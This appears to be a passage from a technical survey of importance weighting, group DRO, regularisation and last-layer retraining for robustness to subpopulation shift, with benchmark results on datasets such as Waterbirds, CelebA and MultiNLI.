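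Many networks can fit the same training data perfectly but differ on new examples. Whether the three methods end at the same network depends on which perfect fit gradient descent finds for each.

### The maximum-margin classifier

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an example is log(1 + e^−z), where the margin z is positive if the prediction is correct and grows with the model's confidence. The loss never reaches zero. Once a linear classifier gets every example right, scaling up its parameters lowers every loss, so the parameters keep growing.

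A one-dimensional example shows what this does to the weights. Suppose the nearest majority example is at x = 0 and the nearest minority example is at x = 1. The classifier's score is c(x − b), where b is the threshold between the classes and c is the steepness. For large margins the loss is close to e^−z, so if the minority example has weight w, the total for these two points is about

e^(−cb) + w e^(−c(1 − b))

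For a given c, this is lowest at

b = 1/2 − (log w) / 2c

With a weight of 10, the best threshold is 0.27 at c = 5, 0.38 at c = 10 and 0.49 at c = 100. As c grows, the threshold approaches the midpoint for any weight. A threshold at the midpoint gives the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017 that gradient descent on the logistic loss tends toward the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example, if the data are separable, meaning that a linear boundary can classify every example correctly. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, gave a simple reason why weights don't change this result. An example with a weight of 3 is equivalent to three copies of it, and copies don't change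 the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally analyzed how the weights' effect fades.

### Experiments with extreme weights

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether the same thing happens in nonlinear networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, there was no clear relation between the weights and the number of images labelled as dogs.

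Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for networks that had the same weights but different random starting points. (The 82% compares majority votes over nine runs, which removes some random variation, so the two figures aren't fully comparable.)

Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels to test whether the weights had little effect only because cats and dogs look different enough for a single classifier to be best under any weighting. The weights still had little effect, because the networks could fit the wrong labels too. When Byrd and Lipton instead discarded part of one class, the networks favoured the other, and weighting the loss did not correct this.

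They also fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases. With extreme weights, the share of pairs that the model labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 passes over the data to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so they would normally stop while the weights still had an effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of these experiments on simulated data and images, with consistent results.

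An L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the parameters to the loss, restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. This fits the maximum-margin explanation, since only the penalty stops the parameters from growing. In the threshold example, holding c at 5 would keep the threshold at 0.27. Byrd and Lipton object that a weight's effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, and nobody has a rule for choosing the two together.

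### The same argument for group DRO

Group DRO changes its weights during training, so results about fixed weights don't cover it. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved a result for changing weights in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. It applies to linear models with squared loss, more parameters than training examples and linearly independent inputs. If each example's weight converges to a positive value and the learning rate is small enough, training converges to the same parameters as ERM from the same starting point.

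Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, and ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same point. Each gradient step changed the parameters by some combination of the training images, so the parameters could move in only six independent directions. Only one point they could reach fit all six images, so the weights affected the path and speed of training but not the final parameters.

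The proof also extends to very wide networks trained with an L2 penalty. If the training loss falls below a small ε despite the penalty, the predictions differ from those of ERM by at most roughly √ε. For the weights to have a larger effect, the penalty therefore has to be strong enough to make the model fit the training data less well.

The theory assumes training without a time limit and networks much wider than those in common use, so it is better evidence about very long training than about a typical fine-tuning run.

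### Stronger regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO under standard settings, with a much stronger L2 penalty, and with early stopping. For the stronger penalty, they raised the coefficient from 0.0001, the usual value for ResNet-50, to 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

| Dataset | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
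| Waterbirds | standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Regularisation made group DRO much better and usually made ERM worse. A network that can't fit all its training data has to make some errors, and the objective determines which examples it gets wrong. With the strong penalty on CelebA, ERM got only 40.4% of the worst group right in the training data, while group DRO got 93.4%. Both networks did about as well on new photographs, so the difference carried over to the test. Group DRO's average accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 95.8% for ERM.

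The type of regularisation also matters. A stronger penalty didn't help BERT on MultiNLI, but early stopping did.

At standard settings on Waterbirds, both methods reached 100% training accuracy, yet group DRO was 17 points better on the worst group. This doesn't fit the simple account. Two networks that fit the training data perfectly can still differ, and the theory implies only that they become alike if training continues long enough.

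### A correction for small groups

Even with a strong penalty, small groups overfit more than large ones, so equal training losses don't give equal test losses. In the group DRO model for Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest.

Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. Group DRO then minimises the highest corrected loss. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the correction is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The corrected losses are equal only when the training loss is 0.23 lower for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on land.

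The correction doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so adding it to ERM would change nothing. In group DRO, it affects which group counts as the worst.

On Waterbirds, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where overfitting differed less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. At C = 4 on Waterbirds, the correction was too strong and performance on the large groups fell.

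### A loss that keeps the weights' effect

Wang and colleagues argue that the loss function, not the size of the network, makes weights ineffective. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as the margin grows, so a small change in the margin can cancel a large weight. They replace cross-entropy with a loss that falls more slowly. In their main experiments, this loss is 1/z when the margin z is above 1 and a rescaled logistic loss below that.

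In the threshold example, the total loss becomes

1/(cb) + w/(c(1 − b))

The steepness c now divides both terms equally, so it no longer affects the best threshold, which is 1/(1 + √w). With a weight of w = 10, the threshold is 0.24.

Their theory also supports using weights larger than the usual ratio. For two classes that form well-separated clusters in many dimensions, they proved that the loss 1/z gives a low error on balanced data if the minority's weight is about the cube of the imbalance ratio. With ten times as many majority examples, the weight would be about 1,000 instead of 10. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 12.5% when the imbalance is severe.

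The experiments with this loss used a cats-and-dogs dataset with ten times as many cats as dogs, and 2% of CelebA. Both test sets were balanced. The larger weights in the table are the standard weights raised to the power 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA.

| Weights | Stopping | Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | Cats and dogs, new loss | CelebA, cross-entropy | CelebA, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
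| None | late | 60.5% | 56.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Standard | late | 57.8% | 60.4% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Larger | late | 57.4% | 63.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Standard | early | 62.5% | 63.4% | 84.9% | 84.0% |
| Larger | early | 61.2% | 63.5% | 85.1% | 85.9% |

After long training, weights helped when the model was trained with the new loss but not with cross-entropy, which supports the argument about why weights lose their effect. The new loss is less convincing as a practical remedy, because on CelebA, cross-entropy with early stopping did better than the new loss with long training.

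On CelebA, with tuning but no early stopping, the new loss reached a worst-group accuracy of 53.3% with weights and 66.5% with group DRO. Ordinary cross-entropy reached 72.1% after examples were discarded to make the groups equal in size, although the standard error was 8.6 points.

### Why stopping early works

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other at step 183. With weights, it learned all these distinctions at a similar pace and made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70.

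One explanation uses a simplified model with a squared loss, in which the features of each training example are free parameters. In this model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples involved. If common classes have ten times as many examples as rare ones, learning to tell two common classes apart takes about a third (1/√10) as long as for two rare ones. Giving the rare classes √10 ≈ 3.2 times the weight makes the learning times equal, but the final model is the same with or without weights.

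This explains why weights matter early in training, but developers can't use it to decide when to stop. The model uses freely adjustable features in place of images, so it can't predict accuracy on new images. In practice, developers choose the stopping point using validation data. Sagawa and colleagues chose it by worst-group accuracy when they compared group DRO with balanced weighting, while Wang and colleagues used accuracy weighted to the target mixture.

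### Retraining only the last layer

Another way to make weights matter is to fit fewer parameters, as last-layer retraining does. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced deep feature reweighting, which trains the whole network with ERM and then refits the final layer on a smaller dataset in which all groups are equally common. Only the smaller dataset needs group labels.

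They found that ERM networks learn features of both the bird and the background. The problem is largely in the final layer, which relies too much on the background. Refitting that layer on balanced data can correct this.

The smaller dataset should contain examples the network hasn't trained on. After ERM, the features may already separate the training examples almost perfectly, so reweighting them would again do little. On new examples the classes usually overlap, so a linear layer has to make some errors, and the mixture influences where those errors fall.

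*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) investigates why last-layer retraining sometimes helps even when the new data are unbalanced. The results gave little support to the initial hypothesis that retraining moves the last layer toward a maximum-margin classifier that is less biased than the original. Convergence to that classifier was extremely slow, and margin size predicted group accuracy poorly.

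The group proportions explained the results better. Retraining did not improve on ERM when the new data had the same group balance as the training set, but it improved on ERM by a large margin when the new data was better balanced. The benefit therefore comes mainly from changing the group proportions.

Retraining only the last layer can't recover information that never reaches it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard useful attributes in earlier layers. They fitted the classifier to selected features from all layers and got higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

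### How large the last-layer weights should be

Last-layer retraining often has only a few examples per feature. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the best weights in this situation. They assume two classes whose features form round clouds of equal spread, and a linear classifier fitted with squared loss. Let π be the minority's share of the data, r = (1 − π)/π the plain ratio of the class sizes, and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. The two classes have equal error rates if the minority's weight is

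r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

With plenty of data, δ is close to zero and the plain ratio is correct. With a 20% minority, the plain ratio is 4, but the formula gives a weight of 5 at δ = 0.1, 7 at δ = 0.2 and 13 at δ = 0.3. Once δ reaches 0.4, the minority's error stays higher than the majority's, however large the weight.

Stromberg and colleagues present this weight as the one that minimises the error of the worse class. Their proof assumes that raising the minority's weight always lowers its error. Solving their equations for a 20% minority, with each class centre two standard deviations from the midpoint, shows that this can fail:

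| δ | Minority weight | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 (ERM) | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| 0.2 | 4 (plain ratio) | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| 0.2 | 7 (formula) | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.3 | 4 (plain ratio) | 7.9% | 5.2% |
| 0.3 | 13 (formula) | 8.4% | 8.4% |

At δ = 0.2, the formula barely improves on the plain ratio for the minority and makes the majority 1.4 points worse. At δ = 0.3, it makes both classes worse. A weight of 13 reduces the effective sample size to 33% of the data, compared with 64% for a weight of 4, and the extra random error outweighs the benefit.

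Discarding majority examples does worse still when data are scarce. At δ = 0.2, it gives both classes an error of 9.1%.

In experiments on photographs, the best weight grew as the retraining set shrank. Straight hair appears in 21% of the photographs in CelebA, and for this trait Stromberg and colleagues counted three effective features, enough to capture 99% of the variation. With 20 examples, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of 3.8, and the larger weight gave a clearly lower error for the worse class. The formula depends heavily on the rule for counting features, which is rough.

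Holstege and colleagues' regression result instead suggests putting less weight on the minority when data are scarce. The two studies had different aims, however. Holstege and colleagues minimised average squared loss on the target, while Stromberg and colleagues wanted equal error rates. There is therefore no general rule that scarce data require a weight above or below the plain ratio.

### Weights for individual examples

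In *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) learn a separate weight for each example. Their method needs group labels only for a small target set and a validation set. It first trains a network with ERM on about 90% of the training data. On the rest, it alternates between fitting the last layer with an L2 penalty and adjusting the example weights to reduce the loss on the target set, a two-level procedure much like that of Holstege and colleagues. Groups with higher losses on the target set count for more, as in group DRO, and an example's weight can fall to zero.

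To adjust the weights, the method uses an influence function, which estimates how a small increase in one example's weight would change a group's loss. The estimated change is

−(gradient of the group's loss) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the example's loss)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and so how far the fitted layer would move. Inverting it would be far too expensive for a whole network, but is practical for one layer. Replacing this estimate with a simpler one that omits H lowered worst-group accuracy by about three points on average across four benchmarks.

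The learned weights generally favoured the minority groups, but in the best models the groups did not all have the same total weight, and weights varied widely within groups. When Qiao and colleagues mislabelled up to 40% of the held-out training examples, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because the mislabelled minority examples got weights near zero. Group weights can't screen out mislabelled examples in this way, because they raise the weight of every example in a small group, whether or not its label is correct.

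The method can overfit the target set, so the validation examples that select the final model must be separate. It also lowers average accuracy.

### Choosing an objective for fine-tuning

Before choosing between importance weighting and group DRO, a developer should check the training loss of each group. If the network fits every group almost perfectly, changing the objective may have little effect unless the developer also stops training earlier, strengthens the regularization penalty, discards examples or retrains only the last layer. The objective is more likely to matter after a short fine-tuning run that leaves some training errors.

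The developer should tune the objective and the regularisation together. On CelebA, the strong penalty raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 46 points and lowered ERM's by three, so comparing them at only one setting could make the choice of objective look either irrelevant or decisive. The developer should choose settings using the measure that matches the aim, which is validation accuracy weighted to the target mixture if there is a reliable forecast of that mixture, and worst-group accuracy if there isn't.

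In Zhai and colleagues' theory, the result of long training depends on the training examples and the starting parameters but not on how the examples are weighted, so a better pretrained model can improve the result when reweighting can't. Because refitting a last layer takes little compute, a developer who is unsure about the forecast can fit one layer for the target mixture and another for the worst group, then compare them on the same validation data.

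## Results on image and text benchmarks

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, balanced weighting and group DRO on three of the four benchmark datasets, fine-tuning ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT on MultiNLI. For balanced weighting, they sampled every group equally often. They tried the same range of L2 penalties for each objective and kept the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Group DRO also included the correction for small groups, which they tuned at only one penalty strength so that the method wouldn't benefit from a larger search.

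| Dataset | Measure | ERM | Balanced weighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | average accuracy | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds | worst-group accuracy | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | average accuracy | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | worst-group accuracy | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | average accuracy | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| MultiNLI | worst-group accuracy | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

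On Waterbirds, balanced weighting raised worst-group accuracy by 24 points and lowered average accuracy by about 2 points. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by another 3.4 points and lowered average accuracy by another 1.6. On CelebA, group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than balanced weighting at the same average accuracy. On MultiNLI, balanced weighting did worse than ERM on both measures, whereas group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4.

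Group DRO clearly beats balanced weighting only on MultiNLI. If we treat the two models' errors as independent, the published standard errors give it a lead of 3.4 ± 1.7 points on Waterbirds, 5.6 ± 3.6 on CelebA and 12.9 ± 2.1 on MultiNLI. The CelebA figures imply that the worst group has about 180 test photographs, so the lead there is about ten photographs. These standard errors also exclude variation between training runs.

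Balanced weighting may have failed on MultiNLI because it doesn't account for how hard each group is. Pairs with a negation word make up 7% of the training data but get half the total weight. A third of that half goes to contradictions with a negation word, which are easy because the word points to the right answer. Group DRO can move weight from easy groups to hard ones. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that balanced weighting overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others. Lack of data doesn't explain the failure, since the weighted training set has an effective sample size of about 27,800 sentence pairs, compared with about 20,000 photographs for CelebA.

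### Which model suits which target

Sagawa and colleagues trained their weighted model only for equal group shares, and most benchmark results on "importance weighting", "reweighting" or "upweighting" have the same target. Developers can't learn from these results how well a model trained for a correct forecast of the group shares would do. Those who have a forecast can still use the results to choose among the three models.

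Suppose the target consists of the training mixture plus some extra examples from the worst group, and let λ be the share of these extra examples. A model's accuracy on the target is

(1 − λ) × average accuracy + λ × worst-group accuracy

ERM has the highest average accuracy, so it leads when λ is small. A more robust model draws level at

λ = average accuracy lost / (average accuracy lost + worst-group accuracy gained)

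For balanced weighting on Waterbirds, this is 1.9 / (1.9 + 24.3), or about 7%. The training mixture already contains some waterbirds on land, so their total share at that point is about 8%. The same calculation for the other models and datasets gives these ranges for the smallest group's share:

| Dataset | Smallest group | Share in training | ERM is best | Balanced weighting is best | Group DRO is best |
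|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 1.2% | below 8% | 8% to 33% | above 33% |
| CelebA | blond men | 0.9% | below 5% | never | above 5% |
| MultiNLI | entailments with negation | 0.7% | below 12% | never | above 12% |

ERM would remain the most accurate of the three until the smallest group became between six and sixteen times as common. A threefold increase, like the one in the hospital example, would leave ERM ahead on all three datasets.

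These figures are estimates that assume all three models do worst on the smallest group. If group DRO's worst group is different, its accuracy on the smallest group is higher than assumed, and it overtakes ERM at a lower share of that group. The table also changes only one group's share relative to the rest. If landbirds on water became more common along with waterbirds on land, ERM would probably lose its lead earlier. The 33% threshold on Waterbirds is especially uncertain, because a change of one standard error in the worst-group gap moves it to 25% or 49%. Near any of the thresholds, a model weighted for the actual target might beat all three.

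Shen and Zhao (2025), in *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling*, also argue that methods aimed at group-balanced or worst-group accuracy lower average accuracy, and attribute the drop to unstated assumptions in earlier work. They propose a single importance-sampling estimator, with versions for known and unknown attributes, and report state-of-the-art results on common benchmarks.

### How much depends on tuning

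Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison and found much smaller differences on the two image datasets. The table shows their worst-group accuracies next to the earlier ones.

| Dataset | Study | ERM | Balanced weighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Waterbirds | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.6% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | Sagawa and colleagues | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
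| CelebA | Idrissi and colleagues | 79.7% | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| MultiNLI | Sagawa and colleagues | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |
| MultiNLI | Idrissi and colleagues | 67.6% | 69.6% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | Idrissi and colleagues | 61.3% | 72.0% | 69.9% |

The two studies' results for balanced weighting and group DRO are within five points of each other. Their ERM results differ by 22 points on Waterbirds and 32 on CelebA, and differences in tuning probably explain most of that gap. Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalties and stopping points. Idrissi and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size. They tried 50 random combinations for each method and dataset and ran each one five times.

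Tuning may also explain why group DRO did less well on Waterbirds in the later study. Idrissi and colleagues don't list the correction for small groups among the settings they tuned, and in the earlier study that correction improved the result on Waterbirds by about six points.

Group DRO averaged 80.5% across the four datasets, and balanced weighting averaged 78.4%. The difference comes entirely from MultiNLI, since both methods averaged 81.3% on the other three. Among the methods that used group labels in training, only group DRO on MultiNLI differed significantly from the rest in a statistical test.

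ERM did well in this study partly because Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to choose its settings and stopping point. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, the mean worst-group accuracy of every method fell sharply:

| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Balanced weighting | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Discarding examples | 78.8% | 68.4% |
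| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Using the wrong selection criterion with group DRO lowered the result by 15 points, about twice the drop from replacing group DRO with ERM and keeping the right criterion. The drop from using the wrong criterion was smallest for discarding examples. A simulation by Idrissi and colleagues may explain why. Its data contained a spurious feature, a genuine one and 1,200 noise features. ERM used the spurious feature for the large groups and memorised the small groups through the noise. Discarding examples and balanced sampling both led the classifier to use the genuine feature, but balanced sampling did so only if training stopped at the right time.

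### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues benchmarked 20 methods on the usual four datasets plus four image datasets and four medical ones. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then ran the best combination three more times.

In the main results, the methods had no access to attributes in the training or validation data, so they used only the classes as groups. Group DRO minimised the loss of the worst class, and reweighting gave each class the same total weight. The test still measured accuracy on the full groups, defined by both class and attribute. The first column below gives the published mean worst-group accuracy, and the second gives the mean without the four medical datasets.

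| Method | All 12 datasets | Eight non-medical datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.9% | 59.7% |
| Reweighting | 63.6% | 59.7% |
| Resampling | 64.3% | 61.6% |
| Group DRO | 64.5% | 61.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 66.2% | 63.9% |

Reweighting's entire advantage over ERM came from the medical datasets. Most of last-layer retraining's lead came from Waterbirds, where it scored 89.0% and ERM scored 69.1%. On the other seven non-medical datasets, its mean was about 60%, the same as for resampling. Waterbirds may have suited it unusually well because the validation set, like the test set, splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. If the retraining used held-out data of this kind, balancing the classes would also have roughly balanced the groups.

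MultiNLI gives a rough idea of the noise in these figures. Its three classes are almost equally common, so reweighting to balance them should score about the same as ERM, but it scored 64.2% and ERM scored 66.4%. The 0.9-point gap between reweighting and group DRO in the overall means is therefore too small to interpret.

Yang and colleagues also ran the benchmark with known attributes. Attributes in the training data greatly helped methods designed to use them, such as group DRO, but made no difference to methods that ignore them, such as ERM. With only classes as groups, group DRO scored 73.1% on Waterbirds, 68.3% on CelebA and 64.1% on MultiNLI. With the full groups, it scored 87–91% on Waterbirds, 87–89% on CelebA and 78% on MultiNLI in the two studies above. Differences in tuning between studies account for some of the gap.

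When the attributes are unknown, worst-group accuracy drops more with discarding examples than with balanced sampling. When Idrissi and colleagues balanced only the classes, mean worst-group accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.2% for balanced sampling and from 78.8% to 69.6% for discarding examples. On CivilComments alone, accuracy for discarding examples fell from 71.8% to 51.2%. Discarding examples from the larger class removes most of the data without breaking the link between the attribute and the label.

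### Which kinds of shift the methods can correct

Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of shift, and most real datasets combine several:

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute predicts the label in training but not in use.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some attributes are much rarer than others in training.
- **Class imbalance:** some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- **Attribute generalisation:** some attributes don't occur in training at all.

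Idrissi and colleagues measure spurious correlation by the mutual information between attribute and label, scaled so that 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means that each determines the other. Calculated from the training counts, it is about 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA and 0.04 for MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, negation is strongly linked to contradiction, but few sentence pairs contain negation. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is why MultiNLI behaves differently from the other datasets.

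To find out where balancing helps, Yang and colleagues trained each network's features and final classifier separately, with or without balanced data. The table shows the percentage-point change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, averaged over the datasets in which each kind of shift dominates.

| Kind of shift | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
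| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlations and class imbalance, nearly all the benefit came from improving the classifier, which fits the finding that ERM networks already learn useful features but combine them badly. For attribute imbalance, only better features helped, and only slightly. Nothing helped when the attributes present at test time were missing from the training data.

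The result for attribute imbalance shouldn't discourage developers who know the attributes. Yang and colleagues classify MultiNLI as attribute-imbalanced, and balancing its classes did not help. But Group DRO with the full groups gained more than ten points over ERM on the same dataset in both earlier studies.

### Choosing the final model without group labels

A developer who lacks attribute labels for the validation data can't choose a model by worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested other selection criteria on six datasets. For each training run, they compared the stopping point selected using each criterion with the one that gave the highest worst-group accuracy.

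| Criterion | CelebA | CivilComments | Mean of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | −5.0 | −3.2 | −1.8 |
| Highest class-balanced accuracy | −4.4 | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | −18.6 | −13.7 | −15.0 |

Choosing by worst-class accuracy lost less than two points on average, and it needs only class labels, which every classification dataset has. The large drops that Idrissi and colleagues found therefore seem to come more from using average accuracy than from the missing attributes. Worst-class accuracy works well when the hardest group belongs to the hardest class, as blond men do in CelebA. It would be less informative if every class had an easy group and a hard group, and the hard groups were equally hard, because the class averages would hide them.

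The choice of criterion and the thoroughness of the search also affect ERM's reported accuracy. The three studies report worst-group accuracies of 47.8%, 57.6% and 79.7% for ERM on CelebA. When a new method beats ERM by 20 points, most of that gap may come from how well its developers tuned ERM.

### The cost in precision

Yang and colleagues found that precision fell as worst-group accuracy rose, probably because of how the groups are defined. When each group combines a label with an attribute, a group's accuracy is its recall, the share of its members that the model labels correctly. A model can raise recall for a rare class by predicting that class more often, but the extra false positives lower precision.

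Suppose 15% of photographs show a blond person, as in CelebA, and two hypothetical classifiers label them. The first recognises 80% of blond people and wrongly labels 2% of the others as blond. The second recognises 92% of blond people and wrongly labels 8% of the others.

| Classifier | Recall | Accuracy | Precision at 15% blond | Precision at 50% blond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 95.3% | 88% | 98% |
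| Eager | 92% | 92.0% | 67% | 92% |

Overall accuracy falls by only about three points, but a third of the eager classifier's positive predictions are now wrong, compared with an eighth of the cautious one's. If the classes were equally common, the eager classifier's precision would be 92%, so most of the problem wouldn't show up on a balanced test set. A developer who knows the target mixture can calculate the precision to expect in use from each group's accuracy and share, but not from worst-group accuracy alone.

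### More classes and more groups

Waterbirds and CelebA each have two classes and four groups, and robust training lowers average accuracy only slightly on both. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger drop on harder datasets. It tested eight methods on five image datasets, including two new ones with four classes each. One of these, SpuCoSun, has 16 groups. Networks learn the spurious feature relatively slowly in its standard version and fast in its second version.

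| Version of SpuCoSun | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 96.0% | 29.3% |
| Standard | Balanced sampling | 79.1% | 69.9% |
| Fast | ERM | 96.7% | 21.9% |
| Fast | Balanced sampling | 78.1% | 64.4% |

On SpuCoSun, balanced sampling raised worst-group accuracy by more than 40 points but lowered average accuracy by 17 to 19 points, compared with 2 points on Waterbirds. By the same break-even formula, extra examples from ERM's worst group would have to make up as much as 29% of the target before balanced sampling became more accurate than ERM on the standard version, compared with 7% on Waterbirds. If many small groups became more common together, balanced sampling would overtake ERM sooner. Because robust training can lower average accuracy this much, a developer with a reliable forecast of the target has more to gain from using that forecast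 on a dataset like SpuCoSun.

Joshi and colleagues found that as the number of groups grew, every method had more trouble closing the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. When the number of groups stayed the same, more classes made it harder to keep average accuracy high. Tuning mattered even more than on the older benchmarks. A bad combination of settings, even one from a carefully chosen range, could reduce worst-group accuracy by over 70%.

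### Groups with only eight images

The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training photographs. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) left most of their small groups with only eight training images and two validation images. They ran nine tests, using two such versions of each of four datasets and a medical dataset with larger groups. For each test, they trained a small network, ResNet-18, from scratch with ERM and then tried to correct it. The table gives the means over the nine tests, with correct group labels for the methods that need them.

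| Method | Adjusted accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Group DRO more than doubled ERM's worst-group accuracy but still left it below 50%. Last-layer retraining did worse, partly because Delzer and Bender had no held-out data to spare and refitted the layer on 32 of the original training images. In most tests, the network already classified all 32 correctly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. On the medical dataset, where the retraining set had 93 images per group and the network still misclassified some of them, retraining raised adjusted accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%.

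Counterfactual knowledge distillation adds new images to the small groups, which reweighting cannot do. A generative model alters each training image until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher then checks the altered image, and if its true class hasn't changed, it is added to the training data with its original label. The comparison somewhat favours this method because the teacher, a network trained on balanced data to stand in for a human expert, provided information that the other methods lacked.

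A group with two validation images can only have a validation accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image moves the adjusted accuracy of four groups by 12.5 points. This made the choice of the final model very unreliable. In one test, where the network had to recognise smiles in photographs with a misleading watermark, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the correct group labels and 40.8% with labels from a clustering tool, even though only 20% of the images the tool assigned to one of the small groups belonged there. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to the tiny validation groups. A developer in this position would probably gain more from labelling or collecting a few dozen more examples from the rare groups than from any choice between weighting and group DRO.

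### Whether equal proportions are the best training mixture

Most benchmark studies treat a balanced training set as ideal. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* tested this by fine-tuning networks on 343 mixtures of each of four datasets and measuring their accuracy on balanced test data. The datasets were subsets of CelebA and CivilComments and newly generated versions of Waterbirds and UrbanCars, which shows cars against different backgrounds.

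The study begins with a theoretical model in which each group's features form a bell-shaped cloud and the classifier is the best linear one for its training mixture. No mixture can beat equal groups here, because the best classifier for a balanced mixture is by definition the most accurate one on a balanced test. But accuracy changes little near this optimum, so many mixtures come close. In one example, training on equal groups gives an adjusted accuracy of 92.1%, and a tenth of all mixtures reach at least 91.8%. Similarly, in the regression with two intercepts, missing the target share by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss.

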